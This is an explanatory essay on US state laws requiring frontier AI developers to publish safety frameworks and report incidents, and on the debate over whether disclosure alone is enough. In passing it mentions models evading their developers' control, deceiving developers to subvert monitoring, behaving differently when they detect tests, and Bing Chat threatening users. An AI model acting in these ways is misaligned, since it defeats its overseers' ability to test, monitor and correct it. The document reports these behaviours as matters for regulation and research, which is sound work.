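# The Debate over Transparency-First Regulation of Frontier AI

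## What the transparency laws require and how they came about

Transparency-first regulation of frontier AI requires the companies that train the most capable AI models to publish how they handle severe risks. It postpones binding rules on what those companies may build or release, possibly indefinitely. California adopted this approach in September 2025 with Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), a year after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047. New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws. Supporters think disclosure gives governments evidence they currently lack. Some critics think this approach leaves companies free to take dangerous risks, and others object that the mandates already go too far.

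### Frontier models, safety frameworks and system cards

A frontier model is, loosely, one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. Legislators needed a measurable definition, so they based it on the computing power used in training. Training adjusts a model's weights, the billions of internal numbers that determine how it turns inputs into outputs, through a long series of additions and multiplications. All three state laws set the threshold at more than 10^26 of these operations, a one followed by 26 zeros. Later rounds of training count towards the total, even when a developer builds on an existing model. The model must also be general-purpose, so a specialised weather model would probably fall outside the definition however much computing it took. A frontier developer is a company that has trained such a model or has begun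 to.

A safety framework (a "frontier AI framework" in the statutes) is a developer's written account of how it tests its models for severe risks, which results it would treat as dangerous, what safeguards it then applies, and who in the company decides. In a typical entry, the company commits that if tests show a model can give a novice real help towards a biological weapon, it will not release the model without certain filters and security measures. A system card, or model card, covers one model. The company publishes it at release to report which tests it ran, what it found and what limits it placed on use.

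Companies wrote these documents for years without any legal duty. Anthropic published its framework in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind had followed by May 2024. A framework gave staff a rule for release decisions, settled before the commercial pressure of a launch, and gave worried governments something to read. Companies also expected regulation and had an interest in supplying the template. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023 that such policies were a prototype for regulation, not a substitute for it. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks that set thresholds for intolerable risk.

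None of these promises had legal force. Senator Scott Wiener, the San Francisco Democrat who wrote both SB 1047 and SB 53, called the companies' commitments admirable but said that voluntary commitments "are not enforceable and rarely work out well for the public". California's legislature took a milder version of this view in its 2025 findings for SB 53. It credited the major developers with making frameworks an industry best practice, but observed that "not all developers are providing reporting that is consistent and sufficient".

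### From SB 1047 to SB 53

SB 1047, which reached the governor's desk in August 2024, would have required much more than publication. According to The Verge's 2024 report on the veto, it covered models that cost more than $100 million to train or more than $10 million to fine-tune (adapt with further training). Their developers would have had to set out testing protocols to guard against disasters such as a cyberattack or a pandemic, and to be able to shut down any model they directly controlled. The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) also describes the shutdown requirement. Firms that rented out the computing power for training would also have had duties. As Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047* explains, a nine-member Board of Frontier Models, appointed by the governor and the legislature, would have overseen the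 field.

Two other provisions of SB 1047 matter most for the later debate. The bill would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling mass casualties or comparable damage, whatever their own policies said. It would also have let the attorney general sue, and seek damages, when a developer's violation had caused harm or threatened public safety. Courts would therefore have held companies to a standard that the companies had not written themselves.

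Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. His main objection in *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024) was that the bill selected models by cost and computing power and ignored where and how people used them. It would apply "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" of a large system but leave alone a small, specialised model that might be just as dangerous, which could give the public a false sense of security. He also wanted any framework to rest on an empirical analysis of where AI capabilities were heading, and thought this one did not. But he agreed with Wiener that California could not afford to wait for a major catastrophe, and he allowed that a California-only approach might well be warranted if Congress did nothing.

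The same day, he announced that he had enlisted leading experts to advise the state. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace led the group, which published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) the following June. Its motto was "trust but verify". Companies, which hold most of the expertise, would design their own safety practices, and government would get the means to check their claims. The approach responds to what Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, call the evidence dilemma. A government that acts early may entrench bad rules, and one that waits for evidence may be too late to prevent serious harm.

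Wiener already had a smaller bill before the legislature, on whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. On 9 July 2025 he announced amendments that would turn it into a transparency law, crediting the working group's recommendations in his press release, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* (2025). The Senate gave its final approval on 13 September by 29 votes to 8 (LegiScan, *CA SB53*, 2025), and Newsom signed the bill on 29 September, exactly a year after the veto. According to the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2025), it was the first state law on catastrophic risks from advanced AI.

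SB 53 still selects models by computing power, a method Newsom had criticised. The big change was in the duties of developers whose models exceed the threshold. Newsom apparently objected less to a crude threshold when those duties were mostly to write things down and publish them. The legislature addressed his point about small models only with a finding that they may pose catastrophic risks in future and that more legislation may then be necessary.

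### What SB 53 requires, step by step

AGORA's online archive of AI laws includes the full text of California's SB 53, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The act requires every frontier developer to publish a basic report with each new model, report serious incidents, respect whistleblowers' rights and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Its remaining duties apply only to large frontier developers, meaning those whose revenue, together with that of their affiliates, passed $500 million in the previous calendar year. The civil penalties also apply only to large developers, so a smaller one that hides an incident breaks the law but faces no fine under it.

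Almost every duty refers to "catastrophic risk", which has a narrow meaning here. It is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm has to come about in one of a few ways:

- the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
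- it carries out a cyberattack, or acts in a way that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft in a human, without meaningful human oversight;
- it evades the control of its developer or user.

Job losses, discrimination and election misinformation are therefore outside the law, and so is a fall in a company's share price, however large.

The central duty is for large developers to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework covering ten topics. Among them are the thresholds at which the company would consider a model's capabilities dangerous, the safeguards it then applies, its use of outside assessors, the protection of unreleased weights against theft, and the risks of using a model inside the company, including the risk that the model gets around oversight. The company must describe its approach to each topic but can choose what that approach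 is, so a very high danger threshold would satisfy this duty as well as a cautious one.

SB 53 requires companies to "comply with" their frameworks as well as publish them. If a framework commits a company to an outside test for biological risk before every major release, and the company skips the test to meet a launch date, the attorney general can now sue for a penalty. Before 2026, the company would have risked at most damage to its reputation. A company with a detailed and demanding framework therefore takes on more legal risk than a company with a vague one.

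Companies may change their frameworks and must review them at least once a year. After any material change, a large developer has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. Because the 30 days start when the change is made, a company can loosen a safeguard and act on the looser version for up to a month before explaining the change.

The transparency report is due by the time a developer releases a new or substantially modified model. Smaller frontier developers have to provide little more than the model's release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions, and a way to contact them. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A system card that contains the required information is enough. The law sets no waiting period, and no official has to read the report before customers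 get the model.

Developers often use a model internally for some time before releasing it. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from this internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. These summaries are confidential.

A "critical safety incident" can take four forms:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and death or injury results;
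- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results;
- a model deceives its developer in order to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

Developers must report such an incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, and must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Only the item on deception can apply before anyone is harmed. If a foreign intelligence service stole a model's weights, for example, the first item would not require a report until someone was hurt. Incident reports are exempt from California's public records law, but from January 2027 the Office must give the legislature and the governor an anonymised, aggregated summary each year.

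A separate clause prohibits false statements, except those that were reasonable and made in good faith. Companies may redact trade secrets and security-related material, but they must describe the kind of material they removed, explain why, and keep the full version for five years.

The whistleblower rules bar developers from silencing or punishing a "covered employee" who tells the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible colleague about a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk, or about a breach of the act. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it. If an employee sues and shows that the disclosure contributed to the retaliation, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way regardless. The main weakness is the narrow definition of "covered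 employee", which includes only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) traced this definition to late amendments. An engineer on another team who finds a problem has to rely on California's general whistleblower statute, which SB 53 leaves intact.

Penalties run up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the attorney general can seek them. For a company that has just passed the revenue threshold, the maximum for one violation is 0.2 percent of annual revenue. SB 53 gives way to any federal law that preempts it, and it overrides city and county rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk.

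An earlier version of the bill required annual audits by independent third parties, according to a summary by LegiPlex, a legislative tracking service. The enacted law does not. Large developers must describe how they use outside assessors and disclose how far those assessors took part, but it appears they can lawfully answer that they used none. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reported that lawmakers had weakened the bill after lobbying by the technology industry. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a critique by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, treats the lack of audits as the central gap, because companies must keep their promises but the state has no systematic way to find out whether they do, and depends on the press, whistleblowers and the attorney general's own suspicions.

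### New York and Illinois

Newsom presented SB 53 as a blueprint for other states, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes, and two large states have more or less treated it as one. New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 19 December 2025 and, on 27 March 2026, an amendment that replaced most of its text with California's (dates from the law firm Wiley's client alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). Illinois followed with SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. It passed the Senate by 52 votes to 5 and the House by 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026, as Dougherty (2026) reported from the ceremony in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI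 Safety Law* (2026) treats the three statutes as a single regulatory template, and their definitions match almost word for word.

The table compares the enacted texts of the laws, including New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. As of early December 2026, only California's law is in force.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act as amended | Illinois, SB 315 |
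|---|---|---|---|
| Signature | 29 September 2025 | 19 December 2025; amendment 27 March 2026 | 6 July 2026 |
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties 1 January 2028 |
| Thresholds | More than 10^26 operations; fuller duties above $500 million in revenue | Same | Same |
| Safety framework | Publish, follow, review yearly | Same, but "in detail" | Same as California |
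| Changes to the framework | Publish with reasons within 30 days | Same | Same |
| Report at each release | Yes | Yes | Yes, with risk summaries in machine-readable form |
| Critical safety incidents | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk |
| Outside audit | None | None | Every year from 2028 |
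| Whistleblower section | Yes | None | Yes |
| Registration with the state | None | Every two years, with a share of the costs | Every year, with a share of the costs |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first, $3 million for each later one | $1 million for the first, $3 million for each later one |

New York's most distinctive addition is a dedicated office in its Department of Financial Services. Developers fund the office, and it can write rules, including new reporting and publication requirements. California gave its Office of Emergency Services no comparable power. The legislature must approve any change to California's disclosure duties, although the Department of Technology will recommend updates to the act's definitions every year.

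Illinois restored the audit requirement that California had dropped. Each year a large developer must hire an independent third party with expertise in the safety of frontier models. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the findings. The auditor can see unredacted documents, though the company may require that they be read on its premises and may forbid copies and notes. The auditor writes a report on whether the company has substantially complied and where it deviated, and the company must publish a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving it. The auditor checks compliance with the statute, and so with the company's own framework, but need not give an opinion on whether the framework is any good.

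MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that the 2028 start date for audits leaves about a year and a half to build a profession able to do them. The statute also postpones the framework duty to 1 January 2028, though summaries of the law tend to mention only the audit delay. Through 2027, Illinois will therefore have incident reports, registration and whistleblower rules, but no framework requirement of its own.

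### The range of regulatory options

These laws fall in the middle of a range of options. Suppose a company has trained a new model and wants to release it next week. Its tests suggest the model could give an amateur real help with a dangerous pathogen, and its engineers have added filters that they believe stop most requests for such help.

- Under voluntary publication, no law applies to the release, and the company shares as much or as little about the tests as it likes.
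- Under a disclosure-only rule, which demands publication and truthfulness but sets no minimum level of safety and requires no outside check, the company may release the model next week if it publishes an honest summary of the tests and does whatever its own framework prescribes.
- Audited disclosure adds a required independent check that the company does what it published. The release still goes ahead next week, and an auditor later looks into whether the company kept to its framework.
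- Under a substantive standard, a legal rule about how safe a model or practice must be, the release is lawful only if the filters bring the risk down to the level that the law sets, whatever the framework says. A court or agency may not decide that until after the release.
- Under an approval regime, a regulator must permit the release or has the power to block it, so next week's date is partly out of the company's hands.

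SB 53 and the RAISE Act require only disclosure, except that they also hold a company to its own framework. Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to produce broadly similar documents. Illinois will require audited disclosure from 2028, and Cooley expects this shift from self-reporting to verification to spread (*Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation*, 2026). SB 1047 and the version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature first passed in June 2025 would have set substantive standards.

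California has since taken a limited step towards audits. On 9 September 2026 Newsom signed SB 813, which sets criteria for independent organisations that verify AI systems, and AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors by 2029, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). But Senator McNerney, a supporter of SB 813, describes its framework as voluntary, and SB 53 still does not require a frontier developer to hire an auditor. Connecticut and Virginia have schemes similar to the two new laws, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026).

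New York and Illinois both require a large developer to have a current disclosure statement on file before it can operate a frontier model in the state. The statement lists names, addresses, major owners and contact persons. Neither act lets the agency refuse a statement because the model seems dangerous, so registration does not amount to safety approval. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day.

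## The case for requiring disclosure first

The state laws rest on the view that governments should first make frontier developers publish how they handle severe risks, and decide about binding limits later, when they know more. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, written by the working group that Newsom enlisted after his veto, gave this transparency-first view its fullest defence. Three weeks after it was published, Anthropic, one of the companies that such a law would bind, proposed its own scheme in *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025). The view also has support on the right, where John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank, argues in AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) that mandatory transparency is the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow.

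An early version came from two people who had disagreed about SB 1047 and still did. In October 2024, less than three weeks after the veto, the policy analyst Dean Ball and the former OpenAI governance researcher Daniel Kokotajlo set out a joint proposal, FAI's *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024). (FAI is the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank.) They wanted developers to:

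- tell the public when they first observe a major new capability in a model, even before release, though perhaps anonymously through a federal institute;
- publish the goals and principles that they train their models to follow;
- publish their safety cases, meaning their arguments for why a model will not cause a catastrophe, without needing a regulator's approval;
- respect whistleblower protections close to those in the final text of SB 1047.

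SB 53 enacts only part of this. For example, developers submit assessments of models they use internally to a state office in confidence, and the law does not require them to publish their training principles.

Ball and Kokotajlo could agree because their proposal did not depend on a forecast. Under it, someone who expects AI to matter about as much as word processing and someone who expects it to surpass human beings within the decade would both learn who was closer to the truth. But both men also said they were deeply uncertain about where AI was heading, so their agreement is weaker evidence that people with confident forecasts would support the proposal. Anyone sure that disaster is two years away has much less reason to spend those years gathering information.

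### The evidence dilemma and evidence-generating policy

The working group took the term "evidence dilemma" from the International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI, a review by 96 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Suppose a legislature wants to stop people from using AI to make biological weapons. If it writes a detailed rule immediately, the rule might make developers block ordinary textbook questions but not the laboratory troubleshooting that would help an attacker. If it waits until an attack shows which kind of help matters, people will already have been harmed.

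Governments had more time to regulate older technologies. Volvo introduced the modern seat belt in 1959, and the US government required belts in new cars in 1968, after nearly a decade of fact-finding and argument. The working group considered seat belts a success but thought society had only a fraction of that time to settle the rules for AI.

Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, has argued that governments should depart from existing law only once they understand AI's marginal risk, the risk it adds to what existing computer systems already make possible. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) reply that this reasoning fits only some rules. They distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with their systems, from process regulation, which governs how they go about it. In the food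 industry, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring nutrition facts on packaging is process regulation. They accept that thin evidence can be a legitimate reason, though not a decisive one, to postpone substantive regulation, but they see it as a reason to introduce process regulation now, because that would produce some of the missing evidence.

An evidence-generating policy is a rule whose main product is information that legislators can use later. Casper and colleagues listed fifteen such measures, including model registration, risk assessments, incident reports and whistleblower protection. In February 2025, by their count, the United States had only one of the fifteen, a government institute for AI safety.

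System cards from the spring of 2025 show how disclosure could inform a later rule. In April, OpenAI reported that its o3 and o4-mini models were close to giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats. In May, Anthropic reported that it had added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. A legislator who read both documents would learn that the companies' own tests put their models near the threshold for dangerous biological capability, roughly how each company defined that threshold, and how it responded. A later law could then require that any model above a stated level of biological capability have filters that outside testers have tried to break. Without the system cards, the drafters would have had to guess at the level. But OpenAI and Anthropic published these findings voluntarily, so the example supports disclosure in general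 better than it supports a mandate. A mandate would add information from companies that would not otherwise publish it, and prevent the others from stopping.

### The argument in six premises

No single supporter sets out the whole case in this form, but its strongest version runs as follows.

1. Developers hold most of the information about what their models can do and how well the safeguards work.
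2. Legislators who write binding rules without that information will often miss the real dangers.
3. Methods for testing models go out of date within months, so rules that prescribe particular tests will age badly.
4. Disclosure costs little, and a legislature can undo it or build on it.
5. A legal duty makes it hard for companies to withdraw what they now publish by choice.
6. The information that disclosure brings out will help legislators to write better rules.

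Legislators should therefore require disclosure before they impose binding limits.

Some of these premises are factual claims that outsiders could check within a year or two, but others depend on predictions about legislatures and companies, which are harder to test before the answers matter.

### What developers know

The working group's main evidence for an information gap was the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores fourteen large developers on how much they make public. On average, they scored 47 percent for information about risks, 31 percent for what they did to reduce them, and 15 percent for their models' effects once in use. Casper and colleagues cite Microsoft's Bing Chat, which in 2023 sometimes became aggressive and threatened its users. Microsoft patched the problem but did not publish a report, which other researchers could have used, on the technical and institutional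 choices behind it.

The group also cited the histories of the tobacco and oil industries. By the mid-1950s several studies had linked smoking to lung cancer, and cigarette companies' own research confirmed the harm, but the companies funded public statements that stressed uncertainty. Oil companies behaved similarly. A 1968 report for the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's trade association, linked rising carbon dioxide to higher temperatures and melting ice caps. ExxonMobil's researchers later modelled global warming with 63 to 83 percent accuracy, while the company told the public that such projections were speculative. In 1980 the institute published an optimistic booklet about the future of fossil fuels, six months after its own task force had heard that climate change could halt world economic growth. The group added that it was not attributing the same motives to AI companies.

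These cases support the premise less well than they seem to, because in both, outsiders already had the central finding. Doctors and epidemiologists had published the link between smoking and cancer, and the oil companies' warming projections matched those of academic scientists. Lobbying and organised campaigns to spread doubt did much of the damage. Compulsory publication would have made the doubt harder to sustain, but legislators already had good evidence and still acted slowly.

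Frontier AI fits the premise better, because nobody outside the company can test a model before its release without the company's permission, and only the company knows what it observed during training.

The premise also depends on developers understanding their own models reasonably well, because a disclosure law can reveal only what a company has found. The working group thought developers could not do this adequately alone, because outside evaluators are far more numerous, come from more varied backgrounds and have no commercial stake in the answer. Companies' terms of service often forbid the kind of probing that these evaluators do, and in March 2024 more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for a safe harbour, a legal protection for good-faith safety research.

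This premise is probably the easiest of the six to check. Independent testers could examine the same models the companies assessed and count the serious problems that the published assessments omit. A low count would suggest that the companies know their models well and report on them honestly.

### Uninformed rules and ageing tests

Ball and Kokotajlo expected ignorance to cause mistakes. A misinformed public could pass harmful laws, or pass none when a response was needed.

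How much a legislature needs to know depends on the rule. Specifying which biology questions a model must refuse takes detailed knowledge of what models can do and what attackers lack. Requiring companies to let outsiders test their strongest models, or to guard the weights against theft, takes much less. SB 1047's ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk also needed little technical detail, since it left the details to the courts. Supporters of disclosure can fairly answer that judges would then have had to decide what was reasonable without knowing what other developers did, and that companies could not have known in advance what the law required. Several years of published frameworks would help with both problems.

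Anthropic argued in July 2025 that rigid government standards would be especially counterproductive because evaluation methods become outdated within months. The speed of change since then partly supports this. In June 2025 the working group recorded a consensus among experts that AI models could not carry out programming or research projects lasting several days on their own. Seventeen months later Ziosi and colleagues described striking advances in coding and mathematics, and models that had found and exploited previously unknown flaws in software. A regulator would now learn rather little from a test that seemed demanding when the group wrote.

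However, the same problem affects disclosure. A system card is largely a report of test results. If the tests are out of date, or if models behave differently when they detect a test, as the working group noted they often can, then an honest and complete system card may still understate the danger. Disclosure laws do not become obsolete as tests age, because they do not prescribe any, but the quality of the evidence still falls. Supporters who argue against standards because the tests are weak must also account for that weakness when they promise that disclosure will produce useful evidence.

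Regulators in other fields also revise binding rules as knowledge changes. Besides seat belts, the working group's success stories are pesticides and building codes. The US Environmental Protection Agency evaluates the safety of pesticides, re-evaluates them as the science develops, and allows conditional registrations and emergency exemptions. Building codes change constantly with advances in engineering. All three examples are substantive rules that require more than publication. But they deal with familiar hazards, and the agencies concerned have had decades to acquire expertise. The premise about ageing tests therefore depends partly on the government's capacity to update its tests. A regulator with enough skilled staff could replace its tests as quickly as companies replace theirs, but California had no such regulator in 2025. Anyone can check how quickly tests age by going through successive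 system cards to see how long each test remained useful before the company dropped it.

### Cost and reversibility

The working group argued that disclosure would cost companies little. They already produce most of the information for their own purposes, so the added expense is mainly editing and publishing it. The group thought the industry could become more open without giving up much security or competitive advantage, since a company loses little by publishing what its rivals already know. Casper and colleagues point out that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had publicly committed to even the most burdensome measures on their list. They add that if a threshold covers a company by mistake, the harm is some unnecessary paperwork.

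Anthropic's support for the idea is some evidence about cost, at least for large companies, because Anthropic plainly expected its own costs to be bearable. It also had reason to welcome a law that put the same costs on competitors who published less. Anthropic suggested a threshold of about $100 million in annual revenue, or about $1 billion a year in research or capital spending. SB 53's $500 million threshold spares some companies that Anthropic was prepared to see covered.

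The public costs of disclosure get less attention. The libertarian Reason Foundation, in *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*, supports SB 53 as a better first step than SB 1047 but worries that companies must file quarterly summaries of internal risk even when nothing has changed, leaving state officials to find the important ones. The working group cited an estimate that the federal cybersecurity agency will need billions of dollars over ten years to administer mandatory cyber incident reporting. An AI scheme covering a handful of companies would cost far less, but it would still need staff who can understand the reports. Outsiders can check both public and company costs fairly easily from the state's staffing and companies' compliance budgets.

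Reversibility is a stronger argument for disclosure rules, but it is harder to establish. Ball and Kokotajlo described transparency as having less downside than other rules, and in a narrow legal sense they were right. A legislature can repeal a publication duty next year, and nobody will have lost a product or moved a laboratory because of it. Approval regimes are harder to undo because they create agencies, procedures and interests that outlast the original reasons for them.

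But the history the working group recounts suggests that early choices, even weak ones, can persist for a long time. Engineers designed the internet's first protocols for a small community of users who trusted one another. In 1988 a graduate student, Robert Tappan Morris, released a program meant to count the machines on the network. It spread out of his control and compromised between 5 and 10 percent of them within a day. Governments responded to individual incidents without reforming the underlying design, and the weaknesses remained as the network became commercial. The working group drew the lesson that safety belongs in the early design. That lesson supports early action, but it fits poorly with a plan that requires only publication while developers settle on their designs.

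The tobacco case fits the reversibility argument even less well. From 1966, a US disclosure law required cigarette packs to carry a single line saying that smoking might be hazardous to health. The companies had lobbied for this line and against stronger warnings, including a South Dakota proposal for a skull and crossbones. The federal rule then preempted, or displaced, tougher state measures. It did not leave the options open, because it came with a ban on going further. SB 53 does not bind California's legislature in this way, and Illinois has already added audits to California's template. Whether disclosure remains a reversible first step therefore depends a good deal on whether Congress attaches preemption to it.

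Winter and Bullock, in *Radical Optionality*, give a different reason to doubt that a government can keep its options open cheaply. They argue that institutions able to govern transformative AI will take years to build, so society must start before such systems exist. A government that collects disclosures but hires few experts and builds no testing capacity may keep a legal power it cannot use. If they are right, governments should spend on state capacity when they pass their first disclosure law.

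### Turning voluntary publication into a duty

The leading developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, but Anthropic worried that they might stop. The temptation to do so may grow as models become more powerful and the findings more embarrassing. A legal duty to publish would ensure that the disclosures "could not be withdrawn in the future". Bailey likewise values mandatory transparency because it holds developers to their safety commitments.

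Under Anthropic's proposal, each large developer would publish a framework and certify that it was following it, and a false statement about compliance would break the law. This would also help whistleblowers. Many existing protections cover only employees who report a breach of the law, and the working group observed that a company may breach its own safety policy without breaking the law. If the company had to certify its compliance, an employee who revealed that the certification was false would be reporting an offence. The proposal let companies certify their own compliance and included no outside audit.

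A disclosure law such as SB 53 requires companies to publish their frameworks, but it does much less to secure the promises in them, because a developer may still loosen its framework. A company that expects lawsuits over its framework also has a motive to promise less in the next version.

Casper and colleagues expect legal duties to improve what companies write down. Lawyers commonly advise firms not to record dangers in writing, because the records can become evidence in court. Without a duty to document risks, a careful company is therefore worse off than one that avoids learning about them. Casper and colleagues would require the documentation, open it to scrutiny, and let courts compare a defendant's practices with those of its peers, so that every company has a reason to match the best. SB 53 requires documentation and allows some scrutiny of it, but does not provide for comparison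 in court, so their optimism applies only partly to it.

Anyone can easily check whether frameworks weaken over time by comparing their published versions, but it is harder to tell whether a given company would have stopped publishing without the law.

### From information to better rules

The argument depends mostly on its last premise, that disclosures will improve later law. If they do not, disclosure is at best a modest consumer protection. The working group expected disclosure to help government make better decisions when buying AI systems, design better policy, and use its limited enforcement resources more effectively. But disclosures can inform a statute only if they contain the right information, someone competent reads them, and legislators act while the information is still current.

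The right information may not emerge unprompted. Casper and colleagues argue that evidence about AI leans towards harms that are easy to measure and have happened before. The space shuttle Challenger completed nine successful flights before it exploded in 1986, and that record was one reason engineers neglected the warnings. A run of reports of only minor incidents could mislead legislators about AI in the same way. Some incidents may also go unreported. The working group cited evidence of poor compliance with mandatory reporting of adverse reactions to vaccines, even though that field has long-established procedures. It recommended starting with a narrow definition of reportable events and widening it as reports came in.

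The group acknowledged the criticism that disclosure can become a substitute for change, which scholars call transparency washing. It proposed making the information public, so that journalists and researchers could use it too, and having a concrete plan for analysing it and basing decisions on it. Reason Foundation fears that the filings will become routine formalities, and says SB 53 should be judged by how valuable the information is. It adds that if the law fails that test, legislators may turn to stricter regulation.

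Requiring disclosure first also takes time. The legislature's first annual summary of incidents is due in January 2027, more than two years after the veto of SB 1047, and any resulting rule will then have to pass and take effect. Legislators could shorten the wait by deciding in advance how to respond to particular findings, as governments do in disaster planning. People who disagree about whether AI will soon help novices build weapons might still agree on what should happen if it does. SB 53 does not set out any such responses in advance.

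Casper and colleagues also answer the opposite worry, that disclosure will lead to heavier regulation. If stricter laws follow, they say, it will be because the evidence persuaded people, which is how a democracy ought to work. That answer holds only if evidence moves legislators. *Newsom pitches California AI rules as US template* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Newsom proposed baseline safety standards, mandatory third-party oversight, emergency powers to shut AI systems down and a cap on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build more capable AI. Newsom, who had vetoed a stricter bill, was asking for binding rules less than a year after SB 53 took effect. This fits the prediction that evidence from disclosure leads to stricter laws, but a simpler explanation is that alarming events reached the news. Telling the two apart would require checking whether the new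 standards draw on details that only the mandated disclosures contained.

### A first step, or enough for now

Supporters of disclosure argue that it is the best first step. They also argue that it is enough for now, so legislators should hold off on anything more until it has served its purpose. These claims are easy to confuse, but a person can accept the first and reject the second, for instance by wanting a disclosure law this year and compulsory audits the next.

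The working group made only the first claim. It called transparency necessary but not sufficient for consumers to make informed choices, and wrote that "independent verification mechanisms are necessary to validate industry claims". The tobacco companies had distorted the public's understanding even when good evidence was available, and the group thought that outside assessment of the oil companies could have led to better policy. SB 53, which has no audit requirement, does far more for the "trust" half of the group's "trust but verify" motto than for the "verify" half. Ziosi and colleagues also regard the law as a critical first step that should be followed by others, and want California to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and assessment.

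Others come closer to the second claim. Anthropic called its framework an interim measure while industry, government and academia developed agreed standards, which might take months or years, and warned against rigid standards in the meantime. The company has since asked for more. Reason Foundation praises SB 53 specifically for staying narrow.

The six premises support the first claim fairly well against doing nothing or prescribing detailed technical standards, but much less well against a law that requires both disclosure and independent audits. An auditor can check whether a company followed its own framework without a statute that contains secret knowledge or a fixed list of tests. An audit requirement is also about as easy to repeal as a publication requirement. The remaining objections, expense and a shortage of qualified auditors, are practical, and a law could address them by delaying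 the start of the requirement, as Illinois's does.

Some of these writers have links to the industry, which is a reason to look closely at this gap. Casper and colleagues complained that an earlier call for evidence-based AI policy, by seventeen scholars, had left out the industry affiliations of five of them. The article later added a general note that some affiliations were unlisted. Several of the seventeen, including Li, went on to work on the California Report. Cuéllar, another of its leaders, has since moved to Anthropic, and Ball has moved to OpenAI. Their arguments should still be judged on their merits, and the working group's insistence on outside verification did not favour the companies. But postponing the check is the part of the sequence that suits developers best and that the premises support least.

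To show that disclosure is enough for now, supporters would also have to show that no catastrophe is likely before legislators have gathered the evidence, read it and passed a law. None of the six premises implies this. It is a forecast about the speed of AI progress, which Ball and Kokotajlo said they were deeply uncertain about when they made their proposal.

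## The case that disclosure alone is too weak

Most critics who find the state laws too weak still want companies to publish safety frameworks. They object that under SB 53 a company can honestly disclose a dangerous practice and then continue it. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) made this argument in November 2025, two months after Newsom signed the law. ARI called SB 53 a good first step but "woefully inadequate" as a federal framework, because it lacks a way to verify what companies report, a minimum standard, a quick way to update the rules and emergency powers. Newsom himself had said the bill "does a little, not enough".

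### No check on what companies report

Large developers must follow their own frameworks, but no state official routinely checks whether they do. ARI therefore expects the attorney general to enforce the law only in fairly egregious cases. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) adds that SB 53 and the RAISE Act ask companies for "summaries" of their risk assessments, so officials receive neither the test data nor the details of the method. An official might read that a model showed little ability to carry out a cyberattack, but be unable to tell whether the testers had spent an hour or a month trying to draw that ability out.

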